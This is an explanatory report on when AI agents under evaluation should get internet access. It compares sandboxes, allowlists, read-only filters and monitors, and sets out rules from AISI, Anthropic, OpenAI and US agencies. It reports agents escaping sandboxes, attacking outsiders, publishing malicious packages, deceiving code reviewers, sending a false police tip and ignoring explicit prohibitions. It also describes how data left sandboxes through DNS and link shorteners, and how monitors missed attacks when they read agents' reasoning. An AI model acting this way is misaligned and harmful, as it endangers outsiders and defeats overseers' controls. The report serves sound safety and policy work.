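| Model | Hacking runs with a severely harmful action | Coding runs with an attempt to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
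| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The simulations reproduced the main behaviours from the real incidents, including malicious packages, attacks on outsiders and attempts to deceive code reviewers. Mythos 5, the model behind the worst real incidents, also stood out in the simulations. But a model's result in one scenario did not reliably predict its result in the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in the coding tasks, yet it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs.

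The Hugging Face scenario set out the whole attack for the model to find. The model could break into a package manager, upload a malicious dataset to an imitation Hugging Face and use a leaked token to read a private dataset containing the flag. Other agents had supposedly left instructions on a message board. Only the version trained on cheating attacked the imitation site, at a rate of 38%, with error bars from about 26% to 52%. OpenAI's agents were different models with different training, so we can't tell from the zero rate for Anthropic's production models whether the simulation would have predicted the real attack.

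None of these tests can show what a model would do if it were convinced everything around it was real. In every hacking run where a model did something severely harmful, it had described at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the entire environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors.

The model was right that everything was simulated. Anthropic admits that the supposedly human messages can read as though an AI wrote them, which would make the model's suspicion reasonable. This is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but not to dismiss the results, since Mythos 5 also called the real internet a simulation and attacked real systems there.

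An evaluator can at least measure how well a model can tell that such scenarios are tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers also tested whether the models could distinguish an evaluation from real use.

Simulations are also limited by what their designers think to include. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated and had no solution within scope. Anthropic wrote that scenario after agents on the live internet revealed the problem. Petri can help search for unfamiliar failures, and Anthropic has found worrying behaviour by trying many hypothetical deployments. But a model playing a software maintainer still can't show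 whether a real maintainer would have accepted the malicious code.

Anthropic suspects that its models tend to believe they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. OpenAI's move to cached pages and simulated environments could encourage the same tendency. An agent with this tendency would be more dangerous if it accidentally reached the live internet.

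### Allowlists and read-only filters

An allowlist gives an agent access to current tools and documentation without anyone having to copy them, and it blocks direct contact with all other sites. A basic list takes minutes to write, although OpenAI warns that finding the right sites may take trial and error. OpenAI's ready-made list of common dependencies shows how broad such a list can become, since it includes google.com and azure.com alongside specialised package registries.

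GitLab, which sells a software development platform, points out that an agent that takes over a permitted service can use any connection that service has. Checking the list of permitted sites therefore means checking what each one can reach, as well as what visitors can post there.

The software may also fail to apply the list. In GitLab's product, if the sandbox can't start, the agent's task by default runs without it and without the network rules, and the only sign is a warning in the log. Administrators can now make such tasks fail instead, but GitLab says that even this setting can't guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own machine image. An evaluator can catch such a failure by trying to reach a forbidden site from the agent's environment before the run.

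A read-only filter can let an agent read the whole public web, which suits open-ended research, including searches for recent vulnerabilities. It stops most attempts to register accounts, send messages or publish code, but the agent can still search for the evaluation's answers or carry out attacks that need only page requests.

The filter also has to cover every route out of the sandbox. In OpenAI's September incident, blocking direct web access didn't stop the agent from sending its questions out through DNS. According to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, Anthropic's agents used link-shortening services to pass information around their restrictions. A short link hides its destination until the service redirects the visitor, so a filter that checks only the first address can miss where a request ends up.

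Building a good filter therefore takes more work than switching off a few request types. The evaluator can also have the filter save every page it delivers. Those pages could become the stored collection for the next round of tests, once someone has removed any solutions.

### Access during one phase of a run

Many tests need the internet only to install software. OpenAI's Codex runs its setup scripts with full internet access, then by default switches the connection off before the agent starts work. This gives the agent tools and documentation nearly as conveniently as open access would, without letting it act on anyone outside the test.

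Harbor, a framework for testing agents, allows separate network rules for preparing the machine, running the agent and scoring the result. *Strengthening agent evaluation environments*, by Tensorlake, a company that sells sandboxes, gives an example in which installation has full internet access, the agent can reach only PyPI and one model provider, and the scoring program has no connection. The sandbox changes its rules without restarting, so installed software and the agent's files stay in place.

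Keeping everything in place carries a risk. In Tensorlake's example, full access returns briefly between the agent's work and the scoring, so a program the agent left running in the background could in principle use the connection. An evaluator can avoid this by stopping every leftover program before access returns, or by keeping the network closed once the agent has started.

This method's safety depends on who is in control while the connection is open. If only a fixed installation script runs, the method is almost as safe as installing the tools in advance. An evaluator could instead let the agent browse and collect tools before revealing its target. The evaluator then wouldn't have to predict what the agent needs, but an agent with live access can still harm outsiders before it knows its target.

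### A person approving each consequential act

Some tests need live services that no one can copy. For these, an evaluator could let the agent read freely but hold every account registration, message, upload or login until a person approves it. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* summarises a proposal by the writer Ava Callegari in which the evaluator would start with simulated services, then move to permitted destinations containing decoy data. The evaluator would then allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval.

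Having a reviewer approve every action is impractical. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the longest had around 2,000 actions. A reviewer who spent one minute on each action would need about 33 hours for that run.

Approving only consequential acts takes much less time but is still hard to fit into a commercial schedule. If an evaluator has 5,000 runs with two requests per run, and each request takes three minutes to review, the reviews take 500 hours. To finish within the 72 hours that Irregular describes as typical, about seven people would have to review requests without a break.

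Someone must also decide in advance which acts are consequential. Creating an account clearly is, but a page request that exploits a flaw in a website may look harmless. The most useful thing for the reviewer to ask is probably whether the person or company on the other end has agreed to take part. This is easier to answer than whether a piece of code is malicious, and asking it in AISI's exercise would have been enough to stop the agent from submitting code to a stranger's project.

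A refused request still shows what the agent was about to do, so the run remains useful. But an agent that notices the approvals may behave better than usual, so requiring approval suits capability tests more than propensity tests. It is also the only substitute here that can include real people, provided they have consented.

### Why monitoring is hard in hacking tests

A real-time monitor watches the run and can block an action or end the run. It adds to the restrictions above but can't replace them, because it has to detect a harmful action to stop it, whereas a sandbox without a connection blocks all internet access.

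Monitoring everything closely would take a lot of computing power, so OpenAI does it in stages. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. Anthropic's new classifier checks for attempts to escape the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

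In a hacking test, ordinary misuse filters flag the behaviour that the evaluator asked for. When Anthropic applied the filters from its public models to transcripts of three of its incidents, every filter was triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. When the researchers gave the filters only the model's actions, the filters still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet. One flag is enough to end a session, so these filters would have stopped the test almost as soon as it began.

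A monitor instructed to allow exercises can make the opposite mistake and let through actions it should block. Anthropic also tested the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews a coding agent's proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The research model's run looked much like an ordinary capture-the-flag task, which the classifier had instructions not to block.

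The agent's explanations can also mislead a monitor. The monitor that would probably have missed Mythos 5's attack flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it saw the model's written reasoning, but about 50% once the researchers removed that reasoning. Yet the same monitor caught the research model only because its reasoning mentioned the harm. Running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it would cover both cases, but would produce more false alarms.

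Anthropic says its new classifier for sandbox escapes reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. But Anthropic built the classifier in response to them, so this is an easier test than catching unfamiliar behaviour.

Restricting access makes monitoring much easier. In a sealed test, any connection to an outside address is a reason to stop, whatever the agent was doing. With an allowlist, the monitor can look for uploads and unusual requests to a few known sites. On the open internet, the monitor has to check whether each of thousands of addresses belongs to the exercise. Evaluators can help by giving it a precise list of permitted targets.

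Detection also helps only if someone acts on it. In OpenAI's September incident, the monitor raised an alert within about 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, and there was confusion about whether to end the experiment. According to ynet, staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after acknowledging the alert.

### The substitutes compared

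The entries below apply if the isolation or filter works as intended. An evaluator can combine several options, for example by installing packages during setup and then giving the agent stored web pages and a simulated mail server.

| Substitute | Needs it meets | Harms it rules out | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and manuals installed in advance | Tools and documentation | Contact with outsiders, finding answers online | The agent may lack something the evaluator didn't predict |
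| Local package copies | A wide choice of software | Contact with outsiders, publishing to real registries | A proxy that fetches missing packages can become a way out |
| Stored web pages | Research and fairly recent information | Posting online, changes to the web between runs | Missing pages, and solutions left in the collection |
| Simulated sites and services | Tasks that involve logins, forms and messages | Harm to real people and systems | The agent may recognise the simulation, and real people may react differently |
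| Allowlist | Current tools and documentation from chosen sites | Direct contact with all other sites | The agent may misuse a permitted site or its connections |
| Read-only filter | Live research across the web | Most posting, messaging and account creation | Answers online, attacks through page requests, and routes the filter doesn't cover |
| Access during setup only | Tools and documentation | Live actions by the agent during the task | Missing tools, and leftover programs if the connection reopens |
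| Live access with human approval | All four needs, if the people involved consent | Consequential acts that the reviewer recognises and refuses | Slow reviews, mistaken approvals, and acts that look harmless |

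## Who now requires a reason before granting access?

Before the incidents of summer 2026, an evaluator could connect a hacking agent to the internet without giving a reason for that particular test, and AISI did so by default. AISI and Anthropic have since made offline testing the default, and three US agencies have recommended limiting agents to a list of approved sites. The rules differ in what someone must show to get a connection, and none is a law.

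Isolating sandboxes is an older idea than AI agents. Insurance Journal reports that technology firms have done it for a generation so that the malware they study can't harm anyone else.

Three US agencies published ten practices on 16 October 2026: the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and CISA, which helps protect infrastructure from cyberattacks. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the practices, and the table compares them with four other rules.

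| Rule | Tests it covers | Who decides | Condition for internet access | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, November 2025 | Its own coding and cyber tests | CAISI, by type of test | None for coding; package installation and named sites for cyber | Its own practice |
| AISI, August 2026 | Its own evaluations, with most effect on cyber ranges | Not specified | Someone must actively justify it | Its own commitment |
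| Anthropic, August 2026 | Its own cyber tests and those of partners who test pre-release models with reduced safeguards | Anthropic and the evaluator together | They can reliably detect and halt out-of-scope runs | A commitment that Anthropic asks partners to make |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Training and evaluation of highly capable agents | Senior leadership, who approve the start of runs | A strict allowlist and a monitored gateway | Voluntary |
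| METR, undated | Cyber tests on its Hawk platform | The parties to the engagement | The terms explicitly include it | Its own rule |

### AISI changes its default

In August, AISI said it would treat internet access as something to be "actively justified rather than a default". The new rule matters most for its cyber tests, because all its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls. AISI said it was building similar controls into its cyber ranges. It described these changes as a lesson for other evaluators too, but it cannot require them to follow it.

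Under the old default, an agent went online unless someone objected, so it had access even when nobody had considered the question. Now it should stay offline until someone makes a case for access. This could help with the failure AISI admitted to, relying for too long on a judgement about earlier models. If staff have to justify access for each new evaluation, they have a regular occasion to ask whether the old reasons still hold.

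AISI hasn't published what a justification must contain or who approves it. Its 2025 sandboxing toolkit left the degree of isolation to senior responsible owners and technical leads, so they might also approve justifications. But if the same people design a test and approve its internet access, they may accept their own reasons too easily.

Alongside the rule, AISI announced that it is introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run, and extra checks that the intended solution to a task works. It also wants evaluators to assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, and to limit in advance what the model could do in that case.

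### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic published its practices on 31 August. They apply in full when partners run cyber evaluations with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents, and Anthropic says it follows them too. They don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic says it has "asked" its partners to commit to these practices. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic will "require" them to. The difference may be small in practice, because Anthropic controls access to its unreleased models and resumed outside cyber testing only with the practices in place. But Anthropic hasn't announced a penalty for partners who break them or an outside check on compliance.

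The default is a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API. Partners should keep the API keys outside the sandbox, since an agent that found one could make its own calls to the model, beyond the harness's control. They should also verify the configuration before every evaluation, because at Irregular everyone believed the sandbox was offline and nobody had checked.

Before the evaluation, partners should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox. It first analyses the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Since this means asking a capable hacking agent to break out, Anthropic wants close human supervision, no internet access and ideally a second sandbox around the first. Partners should ideally test the sandbox at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs and a rare escape could occur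 in any of them.

Partners should also confirm that each task is solvable in principle. An agent whose target is offline tends to look for another way to finish and may leave the intended scope. The prompt should state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries as instructions to the model.

During the run, a monitor that has been given the exercise's scope should watch the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the agent goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. Anthropic's internal classifier goes further by blocking the action. Blocking matters more when the agent is online, because ending a run can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

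Anthropic allows exceptions to the offline default because some evaluations "may require internet access". For pre-release models, Anthropic and the evaluator will then determine whether they can "reliably detect and halt" runs in which the agent goes out of scope. Anthropic doesn't define "reliably". If agents went out of scope in about 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's exercise, a monitor that caught 95% of those runs would still miss about ten for every thousand runs conducted.

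The exception makes it unclear whether the rules cover some tests. Anthropic was already selling Mythos 5 to selected customers when AISI tested it in July, so a joint decision about pre-release models might not cover a repeat of that test. In August, Anthropic was still developing separate practices for partners with access to Mythos 5. The rules also apply only to cyber evaluations, although Anthropic's October restrictions on live access apply to its internal evaluations generally.

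### Need and control

AISI's wording suggests that someone must explain why a test needs the internet. Anthropic's condition concerns whether the evaluator can stop an agent that misuses the connection, so a test can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

AISI's July exercise would probably have passed a loose test of need, since the agents had to download tools. It would have failed Anthropic's test of control, because AISI had no monitor built to watch the runs and took three days to notice what the agents were doing.

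A stricter test of need might also have prevented the harm AISI risked. Downloading tools requires a connection to the sites that host them, not the ability to open email accounts or send files to strangers. If AISI had asked what each part of the connection was for, it would have had little reason to leave the whole internet open. Arguing only that the evaluation should be realistic would not have revealed that the access was too broad.

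Requiring control also has limits, because an evaluator with excellent monitoring could meet Anthropic's condition and connect an agent that gains nothing from the internet. The connection would still add some risk, since no monitor is perfect. The agent might also find the evaluation's answers online, and a monitor that looks for attacks on outsiders could easily miss an agent reading a published solution.

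AISI also promises live monitoring, and Anthropic mentions exceptions only for evaluations that may require the internet. But neither organisation makes access depend on showing both that the test needs the internet and that the evaluator can control that access.

Under METR's rule, the terms of the engagement determine whether access is authorized. Because both sides have to agree in advance, the rule prevents the kind of misunderstanding that occurred between Anthropic and Irregular, but it doesn't ensure that they agree for a good reason.

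### OpenAI's promised review

On 4 August, OpenAI said it would review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks". The review would cover how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope and assesses requests to enable internet access or lower safeguards. It would also cover isolation, credential handling, monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting. OpenAI planned to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to strengthen shared practices.

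This suggests that testers ask for internet access and OpenAI considers the request. It doesn't show what would persuade OpenAI to agree, or whether a government body such as AISI would need OpenAI's permission.

OpenAI announced in August that it planned to monitor its most capable unreleased models more closely and to alert safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, according to Insurance Journal. That would be much faster than the three days AISI took, but an agent can publish a package or message a stranger in far less than half an hour.

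In September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One area is testing for dangerous capabilities, including cyber capabilities. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists principles that include clearly agreed requests and "proportionate" access within legal, security and intellectual-property limits. Here "access" means what the assessor may see of OpenAI's models and systems. None of the listed principles covers what an agent under test may reach.

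The same is true of the agreements that OpenAI signed in November with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and details of monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Its findings could help establish how well OpenAI can detect an agent that goes out of scope, but they won't determine when an outside tester may connect an agent to the internet.

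OpenAI came closer to a default in October, when it called the live internet unnecessary for "most evaluation". The statement does not specify how a tester can prove that an evaluation is an exception.

### Guidance from US agencies

CAISI limited internet access months before the summer incidents, more to keep its results valid than to protect outsiders. It had found agents looking up solutions, so it reviewed what else they used the connection for. According to CAISI, the most common use was installing software packages. In hacking tasks, agents also read documentation and "cheat sheets" for programming languages, and used FactorDB, a website that lists the factors of large numbers, which helps with certain code-breaking problems.

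CAISI decided to run its coding tests fully offline. In cyber tests, it allowed package installation and certain approved sites. It planned to keep monitoring which sites agents tried to use, so that it could adjust the policy if the limits made models look less capable than they were. Records of what agents used in past runs give evaluators a practical way to assess what access is needed, though they might not predict what a more capable model would find useful.

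CAISI also rewrote some of its prompts. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known vulnerabilities, it had told models not to look up any additional vulnerability details, even though it considered downloading the target software's source code fair. The new rule allows models to download the source code, as human researchers often do, but forbids looking up exploit code or detailed analyses of the vulnerability.

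The three agencies' October practices are broader and apply to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should give an agent only the access to sensitive information, systems and tools that its tasks need. They should also limit network access to a strict allowlist and route any required connection through a monitored gateway.

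Operators should assess the risks before a run, and begin only if senior leadership is satisfied with them. One assessment can cover several runs, so an organisation testing at Irregular's scale wouldn't need thousands of approvals. The agencies also recommend preparing ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, with shutdown policies that cover monitor failures. National Law Review says that before restarting after an incident, operators should check that the strengthened controls would have caught it, for example by replaying what the agent did.

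These practices come closer than AISI's or Anthropic's to combining a test of need with controls on access. "Required access" implies that someone has decided the connection is necessary, and the allowlist and gateway limit what the agent can do with it. But leadership only has to be satisfied that the level of risk is acceptable. The summaries describe no separate step in which anyone must show that a local copy or another substitute wouldn't work.

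### Proposals for a shared standard

Irregular has called for an urgent discussion of internet access standards for pre-release model tests and intends to address them in its promised white paper. OpenAI said it looked forward to taking part in the discussion. Until the paper appears, Irregular's clearest procedural commitment is to document each challenge's set-up, assumptions and parameters and agree on them with the customer. This should prevent some accidental connections, but it doesn't establish when a deliberate one is acceptable.

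The network of national AI institutes, whose members include the UK, Japan and the European Commission, has held joint exercises to align how its members test agents. The network could agree on rules for internet access, but taking part in an exercise doesn't by itself bind a member to any.

In October, a group of scientists proposed going further. In an open letter quoted in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, they say organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models should "initially default to air gapping" them. An international body would then standardise methods that allow more outside access, and organisations would have to report containment failures to that body. Dpa-AFX counted 463 signatories from 34 countries, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

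Unlike AISI's and Anthropic's, the proposal covers deployment as well as testing, and a single evaluator's justification wouldn't be enough to establish a safe method. How strict it is depends on what "air gapping" means. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* describes it as physically cutting models off from the internet. That could rule out even Anthropic's default set-up if the sandbox reached the model's API over the internet. dpa-AFX's definition also includes logical isolation, in which software separates the systems.

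### What the law requires

European rules create some pressure to give agents more tools. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, to evaluate them and carry out adversarial testing. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories have to elicit a model's abilities well enough to avoid underestimating them. Their elicitation should match what a realistic attacker could get out of the model and how people are expected to use it, including its access to tools.

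An evaluator could use this to argue for a live connection, especially for an agent that people will use to browse the web. But the Code doesn't require one if a stored copy or a simulated service provides equivalent tools. An evaluator who gave a web-browsing agent no web content would find it harder to claim that the test matches expected use.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code also calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. They propose three levels of access. The lowest lets evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, and the highest lets them examine and retrain it. Like OpenAI's principles, these levels concern the evaluator's access to the model, so a developer could grant the highest level and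 still require the agent to stay offline.

Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with so little time may find it hard to stock a sandbox with everything an agent could need, or to add missing tools and rerun failed tasks. Developers could reduce the pressure for open internet access by giving testers more time with the model.

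Article 55 also requires developers to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An attempted attack that a maintainer stops may not meet this definition. The duty applies to the model's developer, not to an outside evaluator such as AISI or Irregular.

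It is less clear how these duties apply before a model's release. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. None of these provisions sets out when an evaluator may connect an agent to the internet.

The US agencies' voluntary practices cover a wider range of incidents. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, including implicit ones. AISI's July exercise would probably count as a control incident under that definition, even though AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The practices also encourage organisations to report near-misses.

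No US federal law specifically governs these models, according to NDTV, but other rules can still apply to what an agent does online. An evaluator's permission to use the internet doesn't change a website's terms of service. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions in AISI's exercise violated its terms. California has also sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports.

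National Law Review predicts that the October practices will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. If courts use them that way, an evaluator who gave an agent open internet access without an allowlist might have to justify it, even though no statute required an allowlist.

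## What should a justification for internet access prove?

No evaluator or government body appears to have published a standard form for justifying an agent's internet access, but AISI, which committed to giving reasons, has changed its own procedures. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it has since made the three changes it promised in August and worked on how its staff make decisions about risk. It resumed most testing around the start of October.

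Government guidance supplies some of the material for such a form, including the US agencies' principle of least access. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) the most detailed federal guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.

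An evaluator could present the justification as a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. The argument has to show that the test needs the connection and that the risk to outsiders is acceptably low. It can do so in eight steps.

| Step | What the evaluator must show | An answer that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What the test should reveal and which decision depends on it | The test should be realistic |
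| Offline testing | Which part of the question an offline run leaves unanswered | Attackers have the internet |
| Substitutes | Why each one fails for this test | Building copies takes time |
| Least access | Which sites and types of request the agent needs, and for how long | The agent needs to download tools |
| Possible victims | Whom the agent could reach and what it could do to them | The agent has no reason to contact anyone |
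| Stopping violations | How often and how quickly the controls work, from tests | A monitor will be running |
| Approval | Who accepts the risk, and what they stand to gain from the test | The team agreed |
| Reopening | Which events end the permission | Staff will review it when necessary |

### From the question to the connection

A justification for internet access should start from the evaluation question, because an evaluator who starts from the connection can nearly always find a use for it. The question should be specific enough to show what the agent needs. "How dangerous is this model?" is too broad, whereas "Can this model take over this practice network with publicly available attack tools?" shows that the agent needs attack tools but not email accounts.

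The best evidence that offline testing can't answer the question is a set of offline runs that failed for lack of a connection. Evaluators could run a small offline pilot and sort the failures as METR suggests, separating missing resources from missing skill. If the missing connection caused none of the failures, the case for access fails. AISI says it is hard to predict which tools a model will need. That is a good argument against fixing the list of tools permanently, but a weaker one against expanding the list after each round.

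The evaluator then has to consider the substitutes one at a time, because they fail for different reasons. Web pages saved on Monday won't include Tuesday's news, but a simulated mail server works equally well on both days. Cost can be a legitimate reason to reject a substitute, but the evaluator should state it as a figure, because open access saves the evaluator money while strangers bear the risk.

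If some live access remains necessary, each permission needs its own purpose, since a need for tools doesn't justify permission to send email. According to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), the scientists who signed October's open letter want developers to set permissions for models that stay connected in a way that accounts for how hard it is to predict whether a model's behaviour will cause a security failure.

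Even narrow access can be unsafe, so a justification should list the supporting services along with the websites, and include the results of an attempt to break through each one. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI cut back its models' outside connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then used AI agents to look for weaknesses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave the models limited internet access.

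### The people outside the test

Evaluators are bad at predicting whom an agent will involve. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the false police tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted in July. The model was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It told the police that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

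Nobody planning that test would have named a homicide unit as a possible victim. Reasoning from what the connection allows is safer than predicting what the agent will try to do. If the agent can submit forms, everyone who reads submissions from a public form is a possible victim, including emergency services. The evaluator can either accept that risk or block form submissions.

The justification should also cover how victims will find out about an incident. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it, and the police department called the delay "unacceptable". NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving affected outsiders a way to report an incident. This helps only if outsiders can trace the agent's traffic to the evaluator, but an evaluator may resist that for fear the agent will realize it is being tested. One compromise is to list a contact address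 in the network's registration details, where website owners can find it, and keep it out of the agent's prompt. An agent that looks up its own IP address could still find the listing.

Approval should come from someone who can refuse. The US agencies leave the decision to senior leadership, and the Australian guidance is written mainly for senior leaders who authorise such tests. Senior leaders have the authority to refuse, but they are not necessarily independent, since an executive may want the results before a planned release. The agencies also recommend that outside auditors assess an organisation's controls. An evaluator could combine the two approaches by letting an executive approve access only after someone outside the project has checked the evidence.

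A permission should expire on a fixed date, because AISI's trouble came from a judgement that nobody had revisited. It should end sooner if the sandbox or monitor changes, if another laboratory has an incident, or if there is a near-miss, which the US agencies define as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

The decision should also be reviewed when there is a new model, whether or not it is more capable. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Newer models can also behave better, as Claude Mythos 5.1 did in AISI's simulated scenarios, so a review might relax or tighten the limits.

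A justification is useful only if someone can later reconstruct what the evaluator allowed. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an opinion column, proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", like the records software teams keep of which version ran, with which configuration, and who approved it. If an evaluator discovers three months later that a network was misconfigured, it can use the receipts to identify the affected runs.

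### The comparison with animal research

Scientists who experiment on animals already have to justify putting others at risk for the sake of knowledge. In 1959, the zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch proposed three principles. Replacement means using a method without live animals wherever one will do. Reduction means using no more animals than are needed to answer the question, and refinement means changing the procedure so that the animals suffer less. European and British law now require licensing authorities to apply these principles, and to weigh a project's expected harm against its expected benefit before approving it.

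The principles carry over well to the early steps of an access justification. Replacement means using stored pages and simulated services, and refinement means narrowing the connection. Reduction means connecting fewer runs, which evaluators tend to overlook because an extra run takes them little effort. If connecting 50 of 200 runs would answer the question, the other 150 can stay offline.

Reducing the number of runs too far can leave a test inconclusive, just as an experiment with too few animals may harm them without answering its question. For an agent that succeeds 40% of the time, 200 independent runs give a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and 50 runs give about 14. Whether 14 points is good enough depends on the decision the test informs, which is another reason to specify that decision first.

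The comparison with animal research fails because the harm an agent might cause is harder to specify in advance. A licence can limit the severity of a procedure and the number of animals involved because the researcher chooses the procedure, whereas an agent chooses its own actions. AISI could not have applied for permission to deceive one software maintainer, because nobody there expected an agent to try.

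People also differ from laboratory animals because they can give or refuse consent. An experiment on mice may be justified if its benefits outweigh its harms, but researchers who study people normally need their consent as well. A test that deliberately exposes real people to an agent should meet that higher standard. If a test would endanger people only by accident, the evaluator cannot get their consent in advance and has to make the accident unlikely.

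Finally, an animal researcher applies to a public authority that can prosecute unlicensed work. An evaluator that writes a similar justification for its own managers has no such outside check.

### The comparison with penetration testing

Penetration testers, hired to break into a company's systems and report the weaknesses, work under written rules of engagement. SC Media's column lists the usual contents: the targets, the excluded systems, the credentials testers may use, the conditions for stopping, a duty to tell the client about any production data they encounter, and an agreement on keeping or destroying evidence. NIST has offered a template for such rules since 2008, so this field has a standard form.

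Animal licensing is most useful for deciding whether a test should go ahead, while rules of engagement mostly govern how to conduct it. AISI's exercise had no rules about using the internet, and rules of engagement would have filled that gap. The US agencies now recommend giving agents clear instructions on scope, restrictions and rules of engagement.

A penetration test is lawful because the owner of the target has agreed to it. The client can't consent on behalf of GitHub or of a stranger whose project has a similar name. If an agent has access to the whole internet, a contract between the evaluator and the developer covers almost none of the systems the agent can reach.

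Human testers also have more reason to follow the rules than an agent does, because they can lose their jobs or go to prison for breaking them. When they are unsure about a target, they can phone the client. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 sometimes continued its attack despite an explicit prohibition. The Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Evaluators can at least give the agent a command that pauses the run and asks a person whether a target is in scope.

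The column in SC Media identifies another weakness, which also affects human testers. Rules of engagement are based on both parties' understanding of the environment, which was wrong at Irregular. Written rules therefore need to be accompanied by a technical check of the network.

### How good does the monitor have to be?

The step about stopping violations is the easiest to satisfy with a vague assurance, so it helps to put numbers on it. Suppose an evaluator plans 200 runs with open access. In 8% of them, the share in AISI's exercise, the agent makes one out-of-scope attempt, and a monitor stops 95% of these attempts before they can do harm.

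Over 200 runs, the evaluator should expect 200 × 0.08 = 16 attempts, of which the monitor misses 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 on average. The probability that each run contains a missed attempt is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004. The probability that none of the 200 runs does is 0.996^200, or about 45%, so the chance of at least one miss is about 55%, even though the average is below one.

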